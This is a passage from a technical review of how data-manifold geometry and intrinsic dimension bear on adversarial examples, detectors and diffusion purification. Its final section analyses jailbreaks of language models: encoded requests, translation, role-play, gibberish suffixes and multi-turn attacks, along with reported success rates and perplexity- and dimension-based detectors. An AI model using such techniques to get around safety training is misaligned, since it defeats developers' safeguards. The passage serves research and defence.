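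This explanation works only if the second network's boundary follows the moved images closely, but simpler boundaries would also separate them. A flat boundary through the original sheet separates the moved images perfectly, yet it gives no useful answer for the originals, which lie exactly on it. A linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the moved images would get the originals wrong.

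Melamed's later work with Yehudai and Vardi also shows that the model holds only under some training settings. When they trained a network on seven points on a line, the boundary stayed close to the line under standard settings. With smaller initial weights or with regularisation, it crossed the line at almost a right angle, contrary to the model.

### Work from 2026

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the geometry of a network's representations. They trained the network one layer at a time and set a target for the ratio of distances between images of different classes to distances between images of the same class. On MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack fell more slowly than in a conventionally trained network, especially in the deeper layers. The variance in those layers was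 also concentrated in fewer directions.

Squeezing a network's representations into fewer directions did not make it more vulnerable, which is evidence against the idea that the dimension gap inside the network causes vulnerability. This evidence is limited because the main tests used random noise and the single-step attack FGSM, and a network that resists FGSM can still fail against attacks that take many steps.

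*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) looks for vulnerable directions in three models that answer questions about images: Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Each layer of these models multiplies its input by weight matrices that strengthen some directions and almost erase others. When the researchers altered images to spoil the models' descriptions, the internal representations tended to shift towards the directions that the next matrix almost erases. Attacks that encouraged this shift did more damage than six existing methods. The advantage was largest for Qwen, which had the highest proportion of nearly erased directions, and smallest for Gemma, which had the lowest.

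With only three models, that ordering could be a coincidence. The attack also appears to work by moving information about the image into directions where the network loses it, whereas an attack that exploits leftover weights succeeds because the network responds too strongly to a direction it should ignore. The training data may still vary in a direction that a weight matrix almost erases, and the study didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of the representations, so it doesn't test whether the dimension gap makes these models vulnerable.

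## The dimension of the set of inputs a network accepts as a class

Networks trained on the same images share the same dimension gap, but their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0% to over 70%, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, therefore measured a property of the network, the dimension of the set of images it confidently assigns to a class. They argue that adversarial examples exist because this dimension is far too high.

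They call the set a perceptual manifold. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the network gives to class c for an image x whose D pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The perceptual manifold of c is

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

The 0.9 threshold is roughly the networks' average accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Any image that passes the threshold belongs to the set, even if it looks like static to a person.

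To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises log p(c | x) fastest, clipping any pixel value that leaves the allowed range, until p(c | x) passes 0.9. Each noise image yields one sample, and they collected up to a million samples per class. For two combinations of network and class, the procedure never succeeded.

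### Thousands of dimensions against about ten

The table compares these samples with photographs of the same classes. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

| Images | Coordinates | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
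| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| LSUN photographs of one scene type | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Accepted by CLIP for one caption | 150,528 | above 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so it needs a different threshold. Salvatore and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a short caption such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25, so most real photographs of cats would fall outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for that caption. A caption of random letters gave the same dimensions as meaningful ones.

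If high-dimensional perceptual manifolds cause adversarial examples, networks with lower-dimensional ones should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench collection. Dimension clearly fell as robust accuracy rose, although they show this in plots without a correlation coefficient. Nobody had trained these networks to have a low dimension. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

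They also predicted that a noise image should be further from a perceptual manifold of lower dimension. The squared distance between the starting noise and the accepted image rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. When they started from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise.

These distances are upper limits, because gradient ascent may not find the nearest accepted image. A picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 around mid-grey is at a squared distance of about 450 from random noise. If a robust network accepts one such photograph of the class, the true squared distance can't be 600.

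### When the samples look like something

Almost all the samples looked like noise to a person, including those from a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose classes had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, the dog and horse samples were recognisable, with participation ratios of 307 and 289. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable classes were horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

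Comparing classes is useful because a network's classes all went through the same training. However, the researchers judged by eye which samples were recognisable. They also compared each class's dimension with the network's overall robust accuracy, so the results don't show whether low-dimensional classes are harder to attack than other classes of the same network.

Even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. A lower dimension therefore doesn't mean that the samples vary in the same directions as photographs.

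Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, had already found a similar mismatch without measuring dimension. They generated images that produced the same activations as a real photograph at a chosen layer of a network. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people had some success classifying images matched at early layers, but were close to chance on those matched at deep layers. Adversarial training reduced the mismatch more than any other method tried, but didn't eliminate it.

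### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why dimension should affect distance. They replace the perceptual manifold with a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point in the cube of all possible images, and ask how far a random image is from the ellipsoid.

Each coordinate of the image and of the centre has variance 1/12, so their difference has variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, and these contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. Treating the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R, the root mean square of its semi-axes, gives

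E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For D = 3,072 and small d, the squared distance is about 512, the same as between two random images. As d rises, the first term shrinks to zero. In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives only 11 for the same semi-axes because it treats the set as a ball, which leaves out the short axes, where a random image is most likely to fall outside the set.

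Salvatore and colleagues don't compare these distances with the size of a standard attack. Such an attack changes each of 3,072 values by at most 8/255, so the squared length of the change is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The simulated squared distance of 50 is about 17 times as large, so the required change is about four times as long as the attack allows. The formula's estimate of 11 is also too large, and the formula's first term alone exceeds 3 unless the ellipsoid has at least 3,054 of the 3,072 dimensions.

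Squared distances also make the fall look steeper than it is. When the squared distance falls from 512 to 50, the distance itself falls from 22.6 to 7.1, about a third of the original. The model therefore explains why distance should fall as dimension rises, but it doesn't produce imperceptible attacks. Standard networks accept images much closer to random noise than the ellipsoid does, so something besides dimension must bring their classes so close together.

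### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has full dimension. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.95, it also gives more than 0.9 to every image close enough to it, because the probability changes continuously. The manifold therefore extends in all 3,072 directions around that image, in both standard and robust networks. The estimates of 3,000 and 250 describe how the samples are spread, which depends on how the researchers drew them.

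A standard network accepts a noise image after only a small change to the image, so the samples are still mostly noise. Pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, which the small-sample formula given earlier lowers to about 3,063 for a million images. For images of CLIP's size, the formula gives about 131,000. A similar calculation, based on how distances between random images vary, gives a TwoNN estimate of roughly 470 for the small images and 3,500 for the large ones. These baselines, which Salvatore and colleagues don't report, are close to the values in the table for the standard network and CLIP.

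The estimates for these models are therefore close to what the starting noise would give without any network. They still reflect the striking fact that the models accept an image very close to almost any noise image. But the dimension adds little to that fact, and a meaningless caption unsurprisingly gave the same result. The tests of dimension and distance also aren't independent, because the samples keep the high dimension of the noise when gradient ascent stops after a short distance.

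Different starting images could give a very different estimate of the dimension. Without added randomness, gradient ascent turns each starting image into one result. Images of a single colour vary in only three numbers, so starting from them would produce a set of at most three dimensions, even for the same network and class.

The lower figures for robust networks also need careful interpretation. Suppose gradient ascent leaves all the starting noise in place and adds a pattern that varies in ten directions and has a quarter of the noise's total variance. The participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 230, although the samples vary at least as much as before in every direction. A fall to 250 therefore shows that the ascent has given the samples some common structure, but it does not show that the set of accepted images has become thinner.

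The participation ratio also doesn't measure volume. Halving the width of a 3,072-dimensional cube divides its volume by 2^3,072 but leaves its participation ratio unchanged. The dimensions alone therefore don't support Salvatore and colleagues' inference that networks accept exponentially more images than people do.

The TwoNN estimates for perceptual manifolds kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size and hadn't levelled off at a million samples, a further problem that the researchers acknowledge. The networks ranked in the same order at every sample size, which makes the ranking more credible than the values.

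For CLIP, the search method also determines what the samples look like. CLIP scores both recognisable pictures and noise-like patterns highly, and a search that adjusts each pixel separately tends to find the noise-like patterns. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) also used gradient ascent to match captions, but built each image as a sum of layers at resolutions from a single pixel to 224×224. They also shifted the image at random and added noise at each step. The results were recognisable pictures of volcanoes and city streets, with a balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of photographs.

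### What people would accept

The comparison with people has a related weakness, because Salvatore and colleagues use photographs of cats to represent everything a person would accept as a cat. A person still sees a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the human set also has full dimension in the strict sense. A fairer comparison would use the same search method to find the images that people accept and those that networks accept.

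In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes to images with 150,528 values. They showed people each changed image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The changes had a length of at most 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two photographs. People chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the starting image was random noise, they chose it 70% of the time.

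Picking one of nine animals is a much weaker test than 90% confidence, and many of the images made from noise were unconvincing. People were also almost unaffected by changes designed with a standard network. The experiment suggests that the images people would put in a category are more widespread than photographs alone imply, but it doesn't show that people are as easy to fool as networks.

### Whether robustness requires a lower dimension

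Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness "cannot be attained" unless the dimensions of machine and human perceptual manifolds match. A correlation across 18 networks can't establish that, especially when robust training could cause both the higher accuracy and the lower dimension.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that, for very small random changes, a network responds little to changes off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. In experiments, they found this pattern in networks trained for robustness by several methods. Gradient ascent on such a network would add structure resembling real images to the noise, which would make samples more recognisable and could lower their participation ratio. The low dimension would then be a by-product of training for robustness. But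 they also cite work by Ganz and colleagues in which training a network to have gradients that match human perception made it more robust, so robustness and these gradients may each promote the other.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with two of the same authors, found the opposite relation for a different kind of robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and other common corruptions. The study took random flat slices through the space of images and searched each slice for an image to which the network gave a probability of at least 50% for a chosen class. The more dimensions a slice needs before it meets the class, the lower the dimension of the class. Slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, which puts its classes above 3,000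 dimensions. More training data also raised the dimension.

The two results can both be true, since resistance to random corruption differs from resistance to attack and the two methods measure different kinds of spread. Together they rule out the generalisation that better networks have lower-dimensional classes. Averaging several networks' predictions was an exception in the 2022 study, improving accuracy while lowering the dimension. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images matched to several networks at once could look natural, while those matched to the late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable.

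Fort and colleagues also put the participation ratio of CIFAR-10 classes at about 260, which would mean that the most robust networks already match photographs in dimension. That figure can't be right under the usual definition, because they also report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most about 121. The later figure of 10 is more plausible.

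Robustness doesn't logically require low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. A classifier could correctly label every image within the attack limit of a photograph, and divide all other images, including nearly all noise, among the ten classes with high confidence. Its perceptual manifolds would have as high a dimension as those of a standard network, yet no permitted attack on a photograph would succeed. Current training methods may never produce such a classifier, but the geometry doesn't rule it out.

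To test whether adversarial examples arise mainly from the size of the accepted set far from the training data, an experiment could change how a network treats noise and then measure its robustness near photographs. A suitable method appears in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which trains a network to give low confidence far from its training data while keeping its test error about the same. If shrinking the accepted set in this way left photographs as easy to attack as before, its size far from the data could not be the main cause.

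## Detecting and repairing adversarial images by their distance from the data

If adversarial images lie off the data manifold, a defender can look for the displacement and reject the image, or try to undo it before classifying the image. Researchers have tried both, and both did much worse in later, stronger tests than in early ones.

### Local dimension as a warning sign

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed detecting adversarial images by their estimated local dimension. They reasoned that an ordinary image lies on a low-dimensional manifold, so its neighbours lie in few directions from it. An attack can change every pixel, so it probably pushes the image off that manifold. The altered image's neighbours should then come from several manifolds, which together span more directions than any one does, so the estimated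 dimension should rise.

The estimate can also rise for the simpler reason that moving a point away from the data makes its neighbours almost equally distant, and nearly equal distances produce a high estimate. If a point lies on a line with its four nearest neighbours, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the MLE formula gives 1.3 dimensions. If the point then moves a distance of 4 perpendicular to the line, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 4.4, although the neighbours still lie on a single line. The displaced point actually has no finite local dimension, because a small enough ball around it contains no data. A high estimate is therefore better treated as a sign of distance from the data than as a count of directions.

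To build the detector, Ma and colleagues take a batch of 100 clean images and make two altered copies of each, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. They run all three versions through the network and, at every layer, estimate each version's local dimension from its nearest neighbours among the clean images, using 20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. Their CIFAR-10 network gives 26 estimates per image. They then train a logistic regression to combine the estimates into a probability that the image is adversarial. The noisy copies are labelled harmless, so the detector can't succeed by flagging every altered image.

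A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so an image's 20 neighbours usually come from at least two classes. The estimate is therefore not the dimension of any one class's manifold, but detection can still work if the estimate differs consistently between clean and adversarial images.

The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial image higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%.

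| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM: a single step | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| BIM-a: repeated steps, stopping at the first error | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| BIM-b: a fixed number of repeated steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| JSMA: changes selected pixels | 92.2% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Opt: searches for the smallest change | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

In all fifteen cases, the detector outperformed detectors based on the density of nearby data and on the network's uncertainty. When Ma and colleagues trained it only on FGM attacks on CIFAR-10, it still scored 82% to 93% on the other four attacks.

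On CIFAR-10, the estimates separated Opt's images from harmless ones only in the late layers, and most clearly at the output. Opt had moved the images by an average of only 0.37, which hardly affects the distances between photographs. The detector seems to depend much more on how the network amplifies the change than on how far the image has moved from the data.

### Confident errors

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the detector misses many adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence, even when the attack isn't designed to evade the detector. It missed them even when trained on the same attack at the same confidence. Training it on a mixture of confidence levels didn't help, and the detection rate was below 45% for every attack and confidence level they tried. The detector also missed most examples made on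 a different network, though on CIFAR-10 most of those didn't fool the target network.

These results also show that a detector can perform poorly despite a respectable AUC. In several of the CIFAR-10 tests by Lu and colleagues, detectors with an AUC of about 83% had a detection rate of just over 40%. The original scores of 82% for FGM and BIM-a on CIFAR-10 may therefore be less impressive than they look.

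High local dimension is evidently not a general property of adversarial inputs, possibly because of how the estimate behaves at the output layer. Ma and colleagues used only clean images that the network classified correctly, and most of these probably had outputs close to 100% for one class. An attack that only just causes an error leaves the network's output split between two classes. This output is about equally far from the outputs of clean images in both classes, which raises the estimate. If the attack causes a confident error, the output lies among those of clean images from the wrong class, and the estimate can be normal. If this explanation is right, the estimate partly detects split outputs, which unaltered images can also produce.

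Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the detector scored almost 100% on BIM-b, which pushes images well past the boundary between classes. The size of the change may matter too, since BIM-b's changes to CIFAR-10 images were about nine times as long as Opt's.

Ma and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew the method and tried to keep the estimate low. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, and they concluded that the attacker's knowledge of the method didn't make detection harder. But Lu and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues later defeated the same detector with high-confidence examples. The earlier attack had failed because it was too weak.

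### Does a larger change raise the estimate?

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to explain why the estimate should rise with the size of the change. Let s be the distance between the altered image and the original, y the distance between the altered image and some clean reference image, and F(r) the share of the data within r of the altered image. Their upper and lower bounds on the local dimension lie on either side of

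ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s).

This is the two-radius calculation behind the correlation dimension, applied to a single point. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both bounds and the MLE estimate rose as s increased. Weerasinghe and colleagues take this to justify the detectors.

The evidence for that rise comes from the experiments. The formula alone doesn't imply it, because if F(r) grows as rᵐ, the expression equals m whatever the size of the change. The experiments included changes up to 2.5 times the distance from the original to the reference image, and the bounds were numerically unstable for very small changes. An attack within the usual limit of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7, and two unrelated photographs are often ten or more apart, so ordinary attacks are probably near the unstable end of the range. Weerasinghe and colleagues didn't build a detector or test an informed attacker.

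### Keeping every distance

The MLE averages the logarithms of a point's neighbour distances into one number, which discards information. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) introduces multiLID, which keeps each logarithm as a separate measurement. With 20 neighbours at each of 13 layers, multiLID produces 260 numbers per image. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

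It achieved an AUC of 100% for six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The original detector did much worse in the same tests. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its AUC was 56% to 66% for the two attacks that search for very small changes, one of which is essentially Opt.

Perfect scores are a reason to check for shortcuts. In the original procedure, the clean batch contains the unaltered version of each adversarial image, which a real defender wouldn't have. An adversarial image can therefore have its original as a neighbour, whereas a clean image doesn't count as its own neighbour. The noisy copies partly guard against this difference, because their originals are in the batch too. Lorenz and colleagues adopted the earlier evaluation setting but trained only on clean and attacked images. If they built their batches the same way, the random forest may have learned to recognise the effect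 of having the original nearby.

The detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. On ImageNet, a random forest trained on BIM with the original dimension estimates had an AUC of 100% on PGD, a very similar attack, but only 64% on FGSM. Lorenz and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. They tested each attack separately with fixed settings and did not test attackers who try to disguise their images, leaving that to later work.

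### Why gradients give the opposite sign

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measure the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of images or activations. An image's gradient is a vector that describes how training would adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on that image. They usually compute it only for the last layer or two. They report that a set of gradients from adversarial images has a lower intrinsic dimension than a set from natural images, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found for activations.

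The two results are compatible because Ma and colleagues measure where an altered image lies relative to clean images, while GradID's result concerns how adversarial gradients vary among themselves. A group of points can be far from the clean data and still vary in few directions.

Razmjoo and colleagues suggest that adversarial images lie in sharp, narrow regions of the loss, which restricts their gradients to fewer directions. A simpler explanation follows from the formula for the last layer's gradient. For each class, this gradient is the error in the predicted probability multiplied by the image's final representation. If the network assigns a cat image a 99% probability of "cat", the errors are tiny and spread over the other classes in a pattern that varies between images. If an attack makes the network assign the image a 95% probability of "dog", the errors are close to −1 for "cat",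 +1 for "dog" and 0 for the other classes. Adversarial gradients therefore share a simple pattern, which probably lowers their dimension.

Calculating the error in this formula requires the true label, which is a problem for the method. To test an image, GradID adds its gradient to a reference set of gradients from natural images and checks whether the estimated dimension moves outside its normal range. The published procedure takes the image's true label as an input, but anyone who has that label can detect every successful attack by checking whether the prediction matches it. The objection is weaker in the other setting that Razmjoo and colleagues tested, where several clients compute gradients using their own labels and send them to a server. Detection accuracy there was above 95% in simulations with five clients.

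For single images, GradID detected 92.7% to 100% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and 85.4% to 95.3% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. But it flags any image whose value falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images, so it should also flag about 20% of clean images. Razmjoo and colleagues focused on attackers who don't know the method, and left stronger tests for future work.

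### Moving the image back

Purification tries to repair an image by using a generative model to move it back towards the data before classification. For the pictures of the turning head, a perfect repair would replace an altered picture with the closest point on the loop. That would remove any change at right angles to the loop but keep a change along it, such as a slight turn of the head. Purification relies on the manifold hypothesis but doesn't need an estimate of the manifold's dimension.

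Defense-GAN, an early method from 2018, searched the images a generator could produce for the one closest to the input, and classified that image instead. Its success depended on the generator, which might not reproduce even a clean input accurately.

Most recent work uses diffusion models. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) first adds random noise to the image, which swamps the adversarial change and makes noisy versions of the clean and altered images hard to tell apart. The diffusion model then removes the noise, moving the image towards regions where data are common. Too much noise also erases the image's content, and the model may then return a picture of a different class. In experiments with DiffPure, *ADBM* (2024) found that adding more noise steadily raised robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images.

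### How the figures fell

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reviewed earlier tests of such defences and recommended a stronger procedure that follows the gradient through the whole purification process and averages over several random draws of the noise. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, went further by using the same random noise when creating the attack and when testing it. They report that Liu and colleagues independently proposed a similar test.

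| Evaluation of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' original test | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Yuezhang and Wei, noise fixed | 23.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, noise fixed | 16.8% |

These tests differ in some details, but Yuezhang and Wei also compared random and fixed noise within a single setup. Against the same type of attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% with random noise and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered it from 63.7% to 29.5%.

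Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the noise being unpredictable. Attacks computed for different draws of the noise were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over many draws, as Lee and Kim recommend, raised the correlation with the best attack only to 0.17. A real attacker can't usually choose the defender's noise, so 23.7% is probably too pessimistic an estimate for a single attempt. But it better measures what purification achieves by changing the geometry, apart from the effect of randomness.

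### What purification does to an image

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved altered images farther from the originals on CIFAR-10. The average distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell. This contradicts the simplest account of purification, which is that it brings the altered image closer to the original. The purified image can still be a good picture of the same object, since many points on the manifold show the same class.

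With the noise fixed, purification brings similar inputs closer together. A cluster of slightly different versions of an image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, although the whole cluster moved away from where it started. This protects the classifier because clean and altered versions of the image end up close together.

The score explains why the cluster shrinks. For Gaussian data, one small step of size h along the score multiplies a displacement by 1 − h/σ² in a direction where the data have variance σ². With h = 0.01, a displacement keeps 99% of its length if σ² = 1 but only 20% if σ² = 0.0125. Displacements off the manifold, where the data have little variance, therefore shrink much faster than displacements along it. Yuezhang and Wei extend this argument to diffusion models by assuming that the models' score has a similar structure, and the shrinkage they measured at each step is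 consistent with the argument.

The amount of shrinkage also predicts robust accuracy fairly well. On average, purification reduced small random changes to 23% of their original size. If it shrinks adversarial changes by the same factor, an attack of size 8/255 has about the same effect as an attack of size 1.8/255 on an unprotected classifier. Yuezhang and Wei used the size of the change that the classifier could withstand to predict a robust accuracy of 26% to 28%, close to the measured 23.7%. For another version of the purifier, they predicted 41% to 45% and measured 34.9%.

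This is some of the better evidence that off-manifold directions matter for adversarial examples, but the repair is incomplete. A perfect projection onto a flat 26-dimensional manifold, the highest MLE figure for CIFAR-10, would leave only about 9% of a random change's length. The 23% that remains after purification is what a projection onto about 160 dimensions would leave. Either the purifier removes off-manifold changes only partially, or the pictures it can produce vary in more than 26 directions.

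### The latest results

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255, which is 2.07 percentage points above the best earlier result it cites. The method adds much more noise than DiffPure and steers the result towards a ring-shaped region around the input, far enough away to avoid rebuilding the attack but close enough to preserve the object. It takes about 1 second per image, while the slowest earlier method in the comparison takes 47 seconds.

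The 44.23% figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) repeats Lee and Kim's warning that AutoAttack may not test diffusion purification effectively. Nguyen and colleagues also used attacks that average over 20 random draws, but Yuezhang and Wei's results suggest that such averaging leaves intact much of the protection that randomness provides. More noise may therefore have made the attacks less accurate without moving images back to the manifold any more reliably. A test with the noise fixed would help separate the two effects.

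## Whether jailbreak prompts lie off the manifold, and whether dimension detects them

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the set of all prompts strictly has dimension zero, and attackers can't nudge a prompt off the data manifold the way they can nudge a photograph. "Off the manifold" therefore needs a different definition for text, and at least three are possible.

### What "off the manifold" can mean for text

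In the simplest sense, a prompt is off the manifold if its text is improbable. Almost every possible string of tokens is nonsense, and some automated attacks add a nonsense suffix to a request because it happens to make the model comply.

Being off the manifold can also mean that the model's activations for a prompt lie far from those for ordinary prompts. This is the closest equivalent to an off-manifold image, and it could be true of a fluent prompt.

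Finally, the prompt may be ordinary text of a kind that safety training didn't cover. Poems are normal in the text a model first learned from, but the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests may include very few of them. Such a prompt lies on the manifold of text and is out of distribution only relative to the safety training data.

The table shows where the main kinds of jailbreak probably belong. The middle column is the least certain because its entries depend on the model and the layer.

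| Kind of jailbreak | Improbable text | Unusual representation | Gap in safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made gibberish suffix | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Request in a code or cipher | Usually | Probably | Yes |
| Translation or verse | No | Not necessarily | Often |
| Role-play | No | Not necessarily | Sometimes |
| Long conversation | No | Not necessarily | Often |

### Text that safety training missed

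*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of a gap in safety training, under the name mismatched generalization. A model learns from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower one, so it has abilities that safety training didn't cover. The paper's clearest example is a harmful request written in a text encoding that large models learn to read during pretraining. The model reads the request and answers it, probably because its safety training contained nothing similar.

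They also describe a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt puts the model's training to refuse in conflict with its training to follow instructions or to continue text plausibly. Many role-play jailbreaks work at least partly this way. Such a prompt need not be off the manifold in any sense, because the model can classify the situation correctly and still give refusal too little weight.

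Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 adapted from the developers' own safety tests. Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because a more capable model has more abilities that safety training might not cover.

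They also point out that an attacked image classifier makes a mistake, whereas a jailbroken model competently does what its developer tried to prevent. If an encoded request pushed the model into directions where training hadn't determined its behaviour, its output would probably be garbled. But the model decodes the request and gives a relevant answer, so its general abilities extend to the unusual input and only its refusal behaviour does not. The unused-directions account of adversarial images therefore doesn't explain these jailbreaks well.

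The weakness of mismatched generalization as an explanation is that anyone can apply it after the fact. Whenever a jailbreak works, someone can say that safety training didn't cover it, and outsiders usually can't check because developers don't publish their safety data. The best evidence comes from experiments where the researchers know what the training covered. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests using language games, which change the surface of a text by a rule but leave its meaning recoverable. Defences trained on one form of a game failed on even minimal variations of it. The researchers found this weakness in both open and closed models.

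Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, report similar failures when a request is translated, presented in several images or spread over several turns of a conversation without changing its meaning. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same explanation to combinations of attacks that a model can resist one at a time. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies jailbreaks by the stage of training that covered the kind of language they use.

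In these cases, the problem lies in the relation between two training sets, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector that looks only for strange text or activations to find it.

### What a perplexity filter can catch

Improbable text is the easiest kind to detect, because a language model already assigns a probability to every token. The average surprisal of a prompt with N tokens is

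S = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is e^S, and a perplexity filter rejects prompts above a chosen threshold. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Averaging surprisal over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats and a 20-token suffix with an average of 10. The suffix alone has a perplexity of about 22,000, but the whole prompt has an average surprisal of 3.7 and a perplexity of about 40, compared with 20 without the suffix. A list of part numbers or a message full of typing errors could easily score higher. A filter that scores short stretches separately would flag the suffix, but it would also flag harmless text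 such as the part numbers.

A perplexity filter is unlikely to catch jailbreaks that use fluent role-play, good translations or ordinary conversation. A dimension-based detector would be most useful if it caught these attacks, or if it caught gibberish with fewer false alarms than a perplexity filter.

### CurvaLID

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the local-dimension detector from images to prompts. It turns each word into a vector with RoBERTa, a small older language model, and trains a convolutional network to tell which of four collections of harmless prompts a prompt came from. The detector then takes two kinds of measurement from inside this network, without using the language model under attack.

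PromptLID is the estimated local dimension around a prompt. The network's second-to-last layer represents the whole prompt as one vector. If aₖ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and m is the average distance to the k − 1 nearer ones, the estimate is

d̂ = m / (aₖ − m).

The formula works because points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball are, on average, d/(d + 1) of the radius from its centre. If the nearer neighbours are on average 80% as far away as the k-th, the estimate is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

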